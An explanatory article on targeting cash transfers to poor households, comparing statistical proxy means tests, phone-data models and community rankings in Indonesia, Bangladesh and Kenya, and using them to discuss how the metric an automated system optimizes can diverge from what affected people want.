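# When the people affected disagree with the metric an AI system optimizes

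## Two ways to decide who gets help

Where few people have payslips or tax records, a government that wants to give cash to poor households needs another way to identify them. Governments commonly either estimate each household's poverty with a statistical formula or ask the residents of each village to decide who is poor. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared the two methods in Indonesia and found that the formula's lists matched measured poverty slightly better, but the villagers' lists left people more satisfied.

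Any automated system can do well on the measure its builders chose while the people it affects object to the result. Cash transfers are a good case to study because researchers have recorded, in the same villages, what households consume and what residents think of the list of recipients.

### Targets and metrics

An *alignment target* is what an AI system is meant to pursue, such as a measured outcome, people's judgments, or the result of a procedure they have agreed on. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a claim of alignment can be tested only against a target specified beforehand. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Großmann follows here, distinguishes between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can conflict. For example, a man who tells an assistant to find him a quick loan has given a clear instruction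 that may damage his interests.

Großmann also separates what the target should be from what people in fact want, and adds that the target can shift over time, sometimes under the influence of the AI system itself. For cash transfers, this means a survey can establish what villagers want but not whether a programme should give it to them.

A *metric* is the number that a system's builders optimize or use to score it. It always stands in for something else, because a computer needs a recorded quantity and a goal such as a life free of hardship isn't one. Transplant programmes rank patients with a score for the severity of their liver disease, and homelessness agencies use a score for vulnerability. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, treats both scores as proxies for a person's welfare, with a high score meaning low welfare. Großmann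 cites Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal behind it.

Poverty programmes use the formula's score as a proxy for a household's consumption, and consumption as a proxy for how well the household lives. An accuracy test compares the score with consumption, so it cannot show whether consumption is the right thing to measure.

### The formula and the meeting

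*Consumption* is the value of what a household uses up in a period, usually divided by the number of people in it. It includes the rice a family grows and eats as well as the rice it buys. Economists who study poverty in low-income countries often prefer it to income, because households report their spending more accurately than their earnings. Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, an investigation of a formula that the Kenyan government uses to set health insurance premiums, gives this reason. More than 80 percent of Kenya's workers are in the informal sector, where there are no tax or employment records to check.

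Measuring a household's consumption properly takes a long interview, which a statistics office can manage for a sample of households but hardly for a whole country. A *proxy means test* is a formula that instead predicts consumption from traits that are easy to observe, such as the household's roof, size and possessions. Statisticians fit the formula to a survey that recorded both consumption and these traits. The Indonesian government's version drew on 49 indicators, and the Kenyan one has 43 variables. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a count of at least fifty low- and middle-income countries that use such tests to target social programmes.

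*Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank volume (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), reports that opinions of the method differ sharply. Some people welcome it as a replicable, data-driven replacement for selection by political favour. Others find it unacceptable because statistical error is built into it and applicants cannot see how it works. A third group considers it imperfect but still the most realistic option in many places.

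Under *community targeting*, residents or their leaders decide who receives the benefit, usually by ranking households at a meeting, based on what they know about their neighbours. Supporters of the formula assume that a family can hide its income from a government surveyor more easily than it can hide a motorbike, while supporters of the meeting assume that a family can hide its wealth from the government more easily than from its neighbours. Alatas and colleagues give the example of a family whose earner has fallen ill. A formula may class the family as well off because it still has a large house, but the neighbours can see that it is struggling.

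The standard worry about the meeting is *elite capture*, in which local leaders steer benefits to themselves, their relatives or their allies. Grosh and colleagues add that neighbours in dense cities may know little about each other, because people move often and spend their days elsewhere, and that a joint decision may be impossible in places divided by ethnicity or conflict. Many programmes therefore use a *hybrid*, which is any method that combines a formula with community input. For example, residents might nominate households for officials to check with the formula.

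### A village of six households

An imaginary village has six households and enough money for three transfers. The poverty line is $2 of consumption per person per day, close to the line in the Indonesian study when dollars are adjusted for local prices.

| Household | Daily consumption per person | Below the $2 line? | On the formula's list? | On the village's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
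| B | $1.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | $1.80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | $2.10 | No | No | Yes |
| E | $2.60 | No | No | No |
| F | $4.00 | No | No | No |

The formula picks A, B and C, the three households below the line. The villagers meet and pick A, B and D. D is a widow, and C is a couple otherwise like her. The villagers think the widow should have the money.

Evaluators count an *inclusion error* when a household above the poverty line gets the benefit, and an *exclusion error* when a household below the line does not. Measured by consumption, the formula made no errors, while the village made one of each by including D and leaving out C, so it misclassified two of the six households. Evaluators often report each error as a share of the group in which it can occur. The village excluded one of the three poor households and included one of the three non-poor ones, so both rates are 33 percent.

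The budget ties wrong exclusions to wrong inclusions. If *P* households are poor, *K* transfers are available, and *I* of those transfers go to households that are not poor, then *P* − *K* + *I* poor households go without. In the village, *P* and *K* are both three, so each wrong inclusion causes one wrong exclusion. With money for only two transfers, even a flawless list would leave out one poor household. Grosh and colleagues write that in countries just starting to build their welfare systems, some exclusion is inevitable when the budget cannot cover all the poor, and each non-poor recipient adds to it.

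The villagers' choice of D is modelled on a finding by Alatas and colleagues that Indonesian villagers rank widowed households as poorer than other households with the same consumption. The example goes slightly further, since D consumes 30 cents a day more than each member of the couple, but the Indonesian estimates suggest that the choice is still plausible. In the residents' own rankings, widowhood moved a household about ten percentage points towards the poor end of the scale, and a consumption gap the size of the one between C and D would move it back by only about three.

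### Real formulas make mistakes

The invented formula is perfect so that the disagreement over C and D can be considered separately from the formula's errors. No actual programme has a perfect formula, and Grosh and colleagues call errorless targeting a useful abstraction rather than something anyone has observed. In the Indonesian villages where the government used a formula alone, it misclassified 30 percent of households, and the lists missed 52 percent of the poor.

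Kenya's formula seems to have a similar problem. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt it from the government's survey data and list of variables, then compared its predictions with households' actual consumption. Of the households in the poorest 40 percent, the rebuilt model wrongly placed 39 percent outside that group. It overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the very poorest, who would then owe higher premiums than they should. One of them was an elderly farmer in Murang'a County who told surveyors that he and his wife sometimes skipped meals. The model estimated their consumption at well above its true level, in part because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had completed a year of vocational school. Their premium would have been more than two and a half times the correct amount.

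The rebuilt model may differ from the one in use, and Lighthouse Reports did not compare it with any other way of choosing, so the figures do not show that a village meeting would have done better. They do show that people can reject a formula's list for the ordinary reason that it is wrong by its own standard. If the farmer's neighbours protested, they would be accepting consumption as the metric and objecting that the formula predicted it badly. The villagers who prefer D to C disagree with the result even though the formula has measured both households correctly.

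### Need, desert and the right to decide

The villagers may believe that D is worse off than C, whatever the two households consumed last month, because a widow has no second earner to fall back on. That is a claim about *perceived welfare*, how well off a household seems to its neighbours or to itself. They may instead accept that D lives slightly better than C but believe that she should get the money anyway. That is a judgment of *deservingness*, which may rest on need but also on effort, blame, reciprocity or belonging. Perhaps D spent years looking after other people's children, and the village feels it owes her something.

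Respectable institutions often depart from a single welfare measure. Das draws on local justice, a body of political philosophy that studies how hospitals, schools and draft boards share out scarce goods and burdens. Some give priority to those in greatest need, such as the sickest patients waiting for an organ. Selective schools may admit the pupils who will do best afterwards. Battlefield medics treat the wounded who will gain most from treatment, which means passing over some of the worst cases. Das thinks none of these principles is best in every setting, so a village is not obviously confused if it uses a rule other than helping the people with the lowest consumption first.

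A decision based on human judgment may still be unjust. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which patients would get dialysis, a life-saving treatment that was then scarce. Its members relied heavily on patients' "social worth", which in practice gave great weight to economic status. Das cites the case as a warning about training systems on human judgments. Preferring a widow and preferring a man with a good job both depart from medical or economic need, so a designer who wants to respect the first preference has to explain what is wrong with the second.

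The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word *legitimacy*. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if it actually has that right. The studies of cash transfers use the word in roughly the descriptive sense, to mean whether people accept a decision and the way officials or neighbours made it. Acceptance has practical consequences. An earlier national cash programme in Indonesia chose recipients partly by formula, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of anger over its lists.

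*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) applies the descriptive sense to AI. It distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system optimizes the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what gave someone the right to set those objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority. A system could be well aligned and still lack legitimacy. In the normative sense, however, acceptance does not prove a right to decide. Everyone in the village might be happy with a list drawn up by a landlord who had no right to do so, and everyone might resent a list produced by a lawful ministry.

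This dispute is under way in Kenya. Maritim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people about an earlier scheme of free health insurance for the poor for *"Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem"*. Some feared that the new system's proxy means test would fail to capture local definitions of poverty. Most of the interviewees were officials, health workers and staff of aid organisations, so the study is better evidence of the views of people who run such programmes than of the households that depend on them.

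An auditor of the six-household village would record two errors and might recommend the formula. Whether to accept that advice depends on why the villagers chose D. They may think she eats less than she does. They may be biased, perhaps because she is the headman's cousin or because the couple belong to an unpopular family. Or they may know exactly what both households consume and be choosing on some other basis. Better information would correct a mistake, and safeguards might correct a bias, but neither would resolve the third kind of disagreement. Someone would have to decide whether the two dollars or the villagers' ranking defines who should get help, and it is not obvious who is entitled to make that decision.

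## How the welfare metric is built and what its accuracy score leaves out

### From a survey to a list

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, built a proxy means test for Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households there, aiming to reach the poorest 21 percent. GiveDirectly chose these households using their phone records, so the proxy means test's list of recipients was only simulated.

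In March 2023 interviewers visited 5,006 households and asked the national statistics office's standard questions about consumption. From the answers the researchers calculated each household's consumption per person. The same survey recorded 45 traits, including the schooling of the household's head, the number of children and rooms, the material of the roof, and whether the family owned a fridge, goats or a fishing boat. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the logarithm of consumption from the traits:

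log(*c*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₅*x*₄₅ + *e*

Here *c* is consumption per person, each *x* is a trait, each *b* is its weight, and *e* is the part the traits don't explain. (The real equation has more terms, since each type of roof or wall gets its own.) Because of the logarithm, the weights describe proportional differences in consumption. If the weight on owning a fridge were 0.10, the formula would predict about 10.5 percent more consumption for a household with a fridge than for the same household without one. The logarithm also keeps a few rich households from dominating the fit.

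Once officials have the weights, they need only visit any other household for about 15 minutes to record its traits. The computer multiplies each trait by its weight and adds up the results to predict the household's consumption. It then selects households, starting with the lowest predicted consumption, until the quota is full.

In Bangladesh, the traits explained 38 percent of the variation in log consumption. Aiken and colleagues cite figures for other countries from 32 percent in Ethiopia to 66 percent in Peru. A regression predicts the average for households with the same traits, so its predictions tend to be closer to the overall average than actual consumption is. In the Bangladesh survey, the standard deviation was 132 taka per person per day for actual consumption and 71 for the predictions. The poorest households therefore tend to look better off than they are, as Lighthouse Reports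 found in Kenya. This matters more for an insurance premium, which depends on the predicted amount, than for a cash transfer with a fixed quota, which depends only on how households rank.

Even the formula's ranking of households may not be the best one for deciding whom to serve. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* treats the task as reaching as many of the worst-off as possible while serving no more than a fixed share of people. For that task, the best rule is to estimate each household's probability of falling below the consumption cutoff and serve those with the highest probabilities. Ranking by predicted consumption gives the same list only if the formula's errors have the same spread for every kind of household. A fishing family whose consumption is hard to predict can be more likely to fall below the cutoff than a salaried family with slightly lower predicted consumption.

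### Error rates depend on the budget

Suppose a share *p* of households is poor, and the programme serves a share *q* of all households and a share *r* of the poor ones. The exclusion error is 1 − *r*, and the share of recipients who are not poor is 1 − *rp*/*q*. The second rate depends on how many households are poor and how many the budget covers, so the same method can produce very different error rates in different places.

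In *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, Premand and Schnitzer (2018) show how the poverty rate affects measured targeting errors, using the example of a country that pays 20 percent of its people, chosen at random. If 20 percent of the population is poor, 80 percent of the recipients are not poor. If 40 percent of the population is poor, that figure drops to 60 percent, although the method is still a lottery. They add that evaluators divide by different totals, either the number of recipients or the number of non-poor people. With a poverty rate of 20 percent, 80 percent of the lottery's recipients are not poor, but only 20 percent of non-poor people are paid. The literature calls both figures "inclusion error."

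A larger quota also raises a method's accuracy score. When the quota equals the number of poor households, a lottery that serves a fifth of households finds a fifth of the poor, and one that serves three-fifths finds three-fifths. Aiken and colleagues plotted results from earlier studies in Africa and found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of households served. A large programme with a crude formula can therefore score higher than a small programme with a good one.

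The budget determined who counted as poor in the Bangladesh comparison. The researchers defined the poor as the 21 percent of households with the lowest consumption because GiveDirectly could pay that share. The cutoff was $4.03 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, whereas the higher of the two poverty lines for rural Bangladesh was $3.40. Some of the households whose exclusion counted as an error were above both lines.

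Governments can change the quota as well as the formula. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* uses a simplified model from earlier work in which serving more people helps far more than predicting better when the quota is small. With few places to fill, a better ranking can change only a few of the people selected, and each new place has a good chance of going to someone in need.

### Formula, phones and neighbours in Bangladesh

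Aiken and colleagues compared the formula with two other ways of finding the same households. For the first, they took phone numbers from a census of 106,000 households in 201 villages. For surveyed households that consented, the four mobile operators converted five months of records into 1,578 statistics about each phone's use, such as how many people the owner called, which districts the phone was used in and how much credit the owner bought at a time. A machine-learning model trained on the same survey as the formula predicted consumption from these statistics. The average credit purchase had the strongest correlation with consumption, at only 0.19.

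In the other method, 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods ranked every household by socio-economic status, placing a card for each one in order along a string. They knew that each household in the fifth they ranked poorest would receive about $9.

The researchers fitted the formula and the phone model on a random three-quarters of the surveyed households, tested all the methods on the remaining quarter, and repeated this 100 times. These are the averages:

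| Method | Share of the poorest 21 percent reached | Rank correlation with consumption | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Phone data | 32% | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Community ranking | 26% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation compares a method's ordering of all households with their ordering by consumption, and a perfect match scores 1. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all possible quotas, from 0.5 for random choice to 1 for a perfect ranking. Of 1,000 households, 210 would count as poor. The formula would reach about 109 of them, phone data 67, the residents 55 and a lottery 44.

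The formula's lead is large, but the set-up favoured it. Its traits came from the same March survey as the consumption figures, while the researchers scored the residents' November rankings against those March figures. The researchers also let the formula use any trait that helped, including ones a real programme might drop because applicants could hide them.

The residents were also at a disadvantage because they ranked only their own neighbourhood and could not know whether its poorest fifth was poorer than another's. So Aiken and colleagues reran the test to find the poorest 21 percent within each neighbourhood. The formula identified 43 percent of them, phone data 28 percent and the residents 26 percent. The order stayed the same, but the gap between phone data and residents almost closed.

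When the researchers gave the computer the residents' rankings as well as the 45 traits, it reached 51 percent of the poor, no better than with the traits alone. Whatever the residents knew about their neighbours beyond those traits added almost nothing to the prediction of recorded consumption.

### When the less accurate method does more good

Accuracy costs money that could have gone to recipients. Visiting households for the formula cost $1.25 each in Bangladesh, well below the $4.00 median in published studies. The community exercises cost $2.33 per household. Using phone data costs almost nothing per additional household, but it still requires the original consumption survey.

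To weigh cost against accuracy, Aiken and colleagues gave each household a utility of *c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ), where *c* is consumption, and added the utilities up. σ controls how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. They set it to 3, so a dollar for someone who consumes $2 a day counts eight times as much as a dollar for someone who consumes $4. That ratio is a *welfare weight*, which is how much a gain to one person counts in a decision relative to the same gain to another.

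GiveDirectly had about $5 million and roughly 100,000 households to screen. After screening costs, the formula would have left $229 for each recipient, and phone data would have left $236. The extra $7 did not make up for phone data's worse list. The formula achieved 58.5 percent of the utility gain possible with free, perfect information, compared with 45.1 percent for phone data, 38.8 percent for the community and 32.6 percent for a lottery.

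The result was the opposite in a similar GiveDirectly programme in Togo, where phone data achieved 68.1 percent of the possible gain and the formula achieved 65.7 percent. That programme had the same budget but twice as many households to screen, at $4 a visit, and phone data predicted consumption better there.

Which method does more good therefore depends on the budget per household screened. If the formula costs $4 per household visit, phone data does more good below about $15 per household on the Bangladeshi figures and below about $51 on the Togolese ones. Aiken and colleagues examined the social assistance budgets of 95 countries. Ten fell below the lower threshold and 19 fell between the two. In the other 66, the formula did more good.

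### Training and testing on the same yardstick

The formula has an advantage in any accuracy test that uses consumption, because its builders chose its weights to predict consumption. Testing it on new households guards against overfitting to the original sample, but the test still measures accuracy against consumption. The residents had to identify the households with the lowest socio-economic status and, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledge, were not asked to estimate consumption.

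The survey also asked households to rate how much they had compared with others in their village, on a five-point scale from the least to the most. The formula's rank correlation was 0.65 with consumption but only 0.44 with these self-ratings. An index of household possessions, which the researchers built without any consumption data, did worse than the formula on consumption (0.46) but better on the self-ratings (0.52).

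The score for neighbours' private ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.63 on the new yardstick, but that figure is also partly circular, because the average included each household's rating of itself. The score for the public ranking exercises rose only from 0.15 to 0.20, so the choice of yardstick does not explain most of their poor performance in Bangladesh. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found that the formula performed better than other methods when judged by consumption, but about as well when judged by measures such as food security and assets.

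### One survey, divided by heads

The consumption figure is itself an estimate. A family may forget purchases, or the interviewer may arrive in the month of a wedding. If such noise accounts for a quarter of the variation in recorded log consumption, even exact figures for every household's usual consumption would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the survey, and the evaluator would count some correct choices based on them as errors.

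Random noise of this kind lowers every method's score, but systematic error can raise the formula's score. If large families forget more of what they eat, the regression will predict too little consumption for them, and those predictions will count as correct in the accuracy test because the test households made the same omissions.

Consumption also changes after the survey. Programmes usually update their lists only every few years, and Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age. Their own comparison measured consumption once, so it cannot show which method's list would have stayed most accurate over a longer programme.

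The metric also divides by household size. Two people who live together can share a roof and a stove, so they can live better on $2 each than either could alone. Statisticians sometimes allow for this with an equivalence scale. The modified OECD scale, for example, counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3.

The adjustment can settle the dispute in the six-household village. The couple, C, consume $1.80 each, or $3.60 together, which the OECD scale converts to $2.40 per equivalent adult. If the widow, D, lives alone, her figure stays at $2.10, so by this measure the villagers were right to rank her below the couple. She ranks below them whenever the second adult counts for less than about 0.71 of the first. The OECD scale may assume too much sharing for a poor village, where most of the budget goes on food, but an auditor who divides by the number of people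 assumes no sharing at all.

In Bangladesh, switching to the OECD scale barely changed the accuracy scores, which were 50 percent for the formula, 33 percent for phone data and 28 percent for the community. Household size still mattered to the formula. Among households with the same consumption and otherwise similar characteristics, two extra members made the formula about 15 percentage points more likely to select a household, but did not make the community more likely to choose it.

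### The poorest and those who gain most

Even a perfect list of the poorest households might not direct cash to where it does the most good. A cash programme could give priority to those who will gain most, as Das's battlefield medics do. It would then need to predict both how poor each family is and what it will do with the money.

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the two aims conflict, using a GiveDirectly programme that covered 653 villages in western Kenya. In villages picked at random, the charity gave every household with a thatched roof about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending. The researchers re-interviewed 4,749 thatched-roof households, in villages with and without the programme, 9 to 31 months after payments were scheduled to start.

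They then used 16 traits of the kind used in proxy means tests to predict two things for each household: its consumption per person without the transfer, and how much the transfer would raise its total consumption. The method, a generalized random forest, averages many decision trees that split households into groups by their traits. To avoid overstating the accuracy of their predictions, the researchers classified each household with a model that had not been trained on its data.

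The most deprived half of households, those with the lowest predicted consumption, did in fact consume 45 percent less per person than the half with the largest predicted gains. But the transfer raised consumption by 64 percent more in the high-gain half than in the most deprived half. Household size was the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households consumed more per person even without the transfer and gained more from it, perhaps because a family with several working adults can spare one to try a new business.

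A planner choosing between the two halves would favour the most deprived half only if they valued an extra dollar of consumption there more than 1.64 times as much as one in the high-gain half. The published version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) concludes that selecting on deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

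How extreme they would have to be depends on the starting point. The 2022 version took its benchmark from laboratory experiments in Nairobi that measured people's attitudes to risk. Someone with those preferences would accept about $49 for certain in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing, which implies only a mild preference for helping the poor first. Aiken and colleagues' σ of 3 implies a much stronger one. It makes a dollar count about six times as much for a person who consumes 45 percent less, and on the Kenyan averages the most deprived half would easily take priority. Two teams of economists who agreed on every household's consumption could still draw up different lists if they chose different values of σ.

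The conflict also depends on which outcome is measured. Haushofer and colleagues found similar improvements in the most deprived half and the most affected half on an index of food security, which recorded problems such as skipped meals. They caution that the index behaves like a per-person measure, so a fixed payment looks less effective in a large family. Total food consumption showed the same conflict as overall consumption.

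They also warn that a programme aimed at the largest gains could deepen inequalities. Households headed by widows, and those with few working-age adults, appeared to gain less from the money in consumption, assets and income. A formula that chose recipients by predicted gains would probably leave out D, whom the villagers wanted to help.

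## The Indonesian experiments: less accurate lists, more satisfied villages

Indonesia's national cash programme aimed to reach the poorest third of households, but the World Bank estimated that in 2005–06 the programme gave 45 percent of its money to households that were not poor and missed 47 percent of the poor. Citizens were also protesting about the lists of recipients. In 2008 the national statistics office therefore worked with Alatas and colleagues on a randomized trial of different ways to choose recipients, which measured both how accurately each method found the poor and whether residents accepted the result.

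### How the trial worked

The trial covered 640 subvillages in North Sumatra, South Sulawesi and Central Java. A subvillage is a neighbourhood with its own head and, in this trial, 54 households on average. The researchers randomly assigned 209 subvillages to the formula, 214 to community targeting and 217 to a hybrid of the two. They fixed the number of recipients in each subvillage beforehand, at about 30 percent of households overall, so that the methods would differ in whom they chose but not in how many.

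Each chosen household received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a day's wage for an average labourer. People took such sums seriously. In September 2008, more than 20 Indonesians died in a stampede when a wealthy local offered 30,000 rupiah per person in charity.

In the formula villages, government enumerators went door to door and recorded the 49 indicators for every household. A computer then applied weights that statisticians had fitted separately for each district. On average, these formulas explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption, compared with 38 percent for the formula in Bangladesh.

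In the community villages, a facilitator called a meeting. The whole subvillage could attend in a random half of these villages, while only a few people invited by the subvillage head could attend in the other half. The residents first corrected the list of households and spent 15 minutes discussing what distinguishes a poor household from a better-off one. The facilitator then hung a string from wall to wall, labelled "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other, and shuffled a stack of cards with a household's name on each. He held up two cards, asked which household was better off, and placed them on the string accordingly. He then placed each further card where the residents thought it belonged. After about ten cards, he saved time by comparing each new household with the one in the middle of the string. The residents almost always reached a consensus, and at the end he read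 out the whole order so that they could change it. The ranking took an average of an hour and forty minutes.

The residents knew that the households at the poor end would get money and that the government would not alter their ranking. Neither they nor the facilitator knew how many households would get it, so nobody could haggle over the last place. They were asked to say who was better off, not to estimate consumption or judge who deserved the money.

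A separate survey firm had already measured consumption in November and December 2008, before anyone mentioned the programme to the households. It interviewed eight randomly chosen households and the subvillage head in each subvillage, 5,756 households in all. Selection for the programme took place an average of 44 days later, compared with about eight months in Bangladesh. The selected households received their cash in February 2009, and the last satisfaction interviews took place in early March.

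### Three more errors per hundred households

Alatas and colleagues found that the formula misclassified 30 percent of households relative to a poverty line of about $2 a day, while the villagers misclassified about 33 percent. In a subvillage of 54 households, that is roughly 16 errors for the formula and 18 for the villagers. The two extra errors are roughly equivalent to one household above the line taking the place of one below it.

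The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the two methods were in fact equally accurate, a gap this large would turn up by chance more than one time in twenty, though less than one time in ten. Most of the gap came from households near the poverty line:

| Households, by measured consumption | Misclassified by the formula | Difference under community targeting |
|---|---|---|
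| Richer half of the non-poor | 13% | +2.8 points |
| Poorer half of the non-poor | 23% | +6.7 points |
| Less poor half of the poor | 55% | +4.9 points |
| Poorest half of the poor | 48% | −1.3 points |
| All households | 30% | +3.1 points |

Among the four groups, only the 6.7-point difference is statistically significant. The villagers typically erred by including households somewhat above the line. They reached the very poorest at least as well as the formula did, and a larger share of their recipients consumed less than $1 a day.

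The villagers also came much closer to the formula's accuracy than the residents in Bangladesh. Within a subvillage, the rank correlation with consumption was 0.45 for the formula's list and about 0.39 for the villagers' list. In Bangladesh the figures were 0.65 and 0.15, although the researchers there compared households across a whole district.

The Indonesian design spared the villagers that handicap. A government can use a formula's estimates to give more places to poorer subvillages, but the researchers ruled this out by fixing the number of places in advance. They calculate that the formula's lead would otherwise have been six percentage points, not three. The three-point figure therefore measures the accuracy lost when residents choose within a quota that someone else has set. It would understate the loss in a system where villages also had to settle how much money each should get.

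The researchers had expected residents to do worse in cities, where neighbours may not know each other well. But the overall error gap did not differ significantly between urban and rural areas, and the estimate was in the opposite direction to the one they expected. Nor did the gap differ significantly with inequality or with how many households were related.

### What the errors cost the poor

An error rate counts all mistakes equally. But giving $3 to a household just above the line is a smaller mistake than giving it to the richest family in the village, and leaving out the poorest family is worse than leaving out one nearly above the line. To estimate the effect of these mistakes on poverty, Alatas and colleagues simulated a transfer of 100,000 rupiah (about $10) a month, the amount the national programme paid. They added the money to the consumption of each household on the lists and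 recalculated poverty.

Without any transfer, 33.86 percent of people were below the poverty line. The formula's list brought this down to 31.45 percent and the villagers' list to 32.03 percent. Per thousand people, the formula's list would lift about 24 over the line and the villagers' list about 18. Six people in a thousand is a small difference in the poverty rate, but it is about a quarter of the formula's reduction.

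The headcount is the measure least favourable to the villagers, because it does not count help given to someone who remains below the line. The *poverty gap*, which does, is the average distance by which people fall short of the line, as a percentage of the line, with everyone above it counted as zero. It fell from 9.45 to 8.37 under the formula and to 8.40 under the villagers, so the villagers' list achieved 97 percent of the formula's reduction. The villagers did better on a lower line that only the very poor fall below, reducing the share of people under it from 15.64 to 13.68 percent, while the formula reduced it to 14.02. None of these differences between the two methods is statistically significant.

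The recipients the villagers chose consumed about 3 percent more on average than the formula's recipients, but this difference was not significant either, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 percent less to 13 percent more. The researchers also compared how much an extra dollar would be worth to the average recipient under each method and found no difference. They tested values from 1 to 5 for σ, which measures how quickly money loses value as people get richer. The villagers' list had more people just above the line but also more of the very poor, and the two roughly cancelled out.

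The measured welfare loss from letting the villagers choose was very small, and on some measures there was none. The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss, but these figures give little support for overruling the villagers on the grounds that their list is bad for the poor.

Community targeting was also cheaper, at $65 per village compared with $146 for the formula. Adding the value of the residents' own time raises the figures to $110 and $153. If a programme redrew its lists every year, the administrative cost would be about 3,100 rupiah per recipient per month for the meetings and 7,000 for the formula. If these costs came out of a monthly transfer of 100,000 rupiah, each recipient in the community villages would get about 4 percent more than one in the formula villages. The researchers reran the simulation with these costs and reached the same conclusions.

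### Fewer complaints

After choosing the recipients, programme staff posted the list in two public places, such as a food stall or a mosque. They left a box and a stack of anonymous cards beside it so that readers could say whether they were satisfied with the list, and whether it left out any poor households or included any that were not poor. Alatas and colleagues also interviewed the subvillage heads and collected reports from the facilitators who handed out the money. In Central Java only, they returned to three of the surveyed households in each subvillage.

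| | Formula | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the box, per subvillage | 1.69 | 0.61 |
| Complaints made to the subvillage head | 4.34 | 1.66 |
| Households a resident would add to the list | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| Households a resident would remove | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% |
| Facilitators who had difficulty handing out the money | 13.5% | 7.3% |

(The community column adds the estimated effect of community targeting to the average in the formula villages.)

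All these differences are statistically significant. The 1.09 fewer complaints per box are a drop of nearly two-thirds. A lower number of comments doesn't explain the drop, because boxes held about 11 comments each in the formula villages and about 10 in the community villages, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of the evidence comes from behavior rather than interviews. Subvillage heads could have the cash handed out at an open meeting or, if they expected trouble, ask the facilitator to deliver it door to door. They chose open meetings in 58 percent of the formula villages and 66 percent of the community villages.

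Households in the formula villages were still fairly satisfied with the selection, rating it 3.04 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. Community targeting raised this by 0.25. It raised the heads' ratings far more, from 2.46 to 3.40. The heads have to deal with complaints, so they may have had their own reasons to prefer a list that residents drew up themselves.

Alatas and colleagues concluded that because the differences in poverty were so small and the gain in satisfaction so large, it was not clear that a government should overrule the villagers and rely on consumption as the measure of poverty. This conclusion may not hold for larger payments, because people who behave well at a meeting about $3 may fight over a sum that could change their lives.

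### Nearly $1,000 per household

*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when the stakes were higher and when the whole country adopted the method. Four of its seven authors had also worked on the first trial.

The stakes were higher in the experiment on the Family Hope Programme, which pays poor families about $150 a year for six years if they send their children to school and attend health checks. In 2011 the government was expanding the programme to new districts and agreed to randomize the method of choosing recipients across villages. The programme was for roughly the poorest 5 percent of households, and only those with children or a pregnant woman could join. Officials used a formula in 200 villages, and residents had full control of the list in another 100. Their meetings began with cards for the households that a government census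 had ranked poorest, enough to fill about three-quarters of the places. The residents then proposed others, ranked them all and could drop anyone the government had suggested. There were further groups, including one in which residents could add names but not remove any.

In a 2014 report on this experiment, Alatas and colleagues found that the community villages again misclassified more households, partly because their lists were longer. Their lists included about 7.7 percent of the surveyed households, compared with 4.3 percent in the formula villages, and when so few people qualify, most extra names are bound to be wrong. Comparing recipients' consumption depends less on the length of the list. Recipients in the community villages consumed about 6 percent more than those in the formula villages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

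The simulated effects on poverty were again close. A transfer of the programme's average size reduced the share of people below the poverty line from 15.62 to 15.27 percent with formula targeting and to 15.40 percent with community targeting. The villagers' advantage in reaching the very poorest was less clear than in the first trial. The researchers report some gains, but in the simulation the formula lowered the share of very poor people slightly more.

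The saving to the government was larger this time. For 200 villages, the government would have spent about $12,000 on community meetings, compared with $120,000 on the formula. Residents' time and travel cost more with the meetings, about $67,000 compared with $9,000, but the total was still lower, at about $79,000 compared with $130,000.

People still preferred the community method when far more money was at stake. Alatas and colleagues asked residents for ten judgments of the selection, and eight were more favorable in the community villages than in the formula villages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perceived fairness of the process was 0.55 in the community villages and 0.49 in the formula villages, and willingness to use the same method again was 0.69 and 0.59. Only about 30 percent of respondents in the formula villages could say how satisfied they were with the process, compared with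 52 percent in the community villages, so the averages reflect the opinions of rather different groups.

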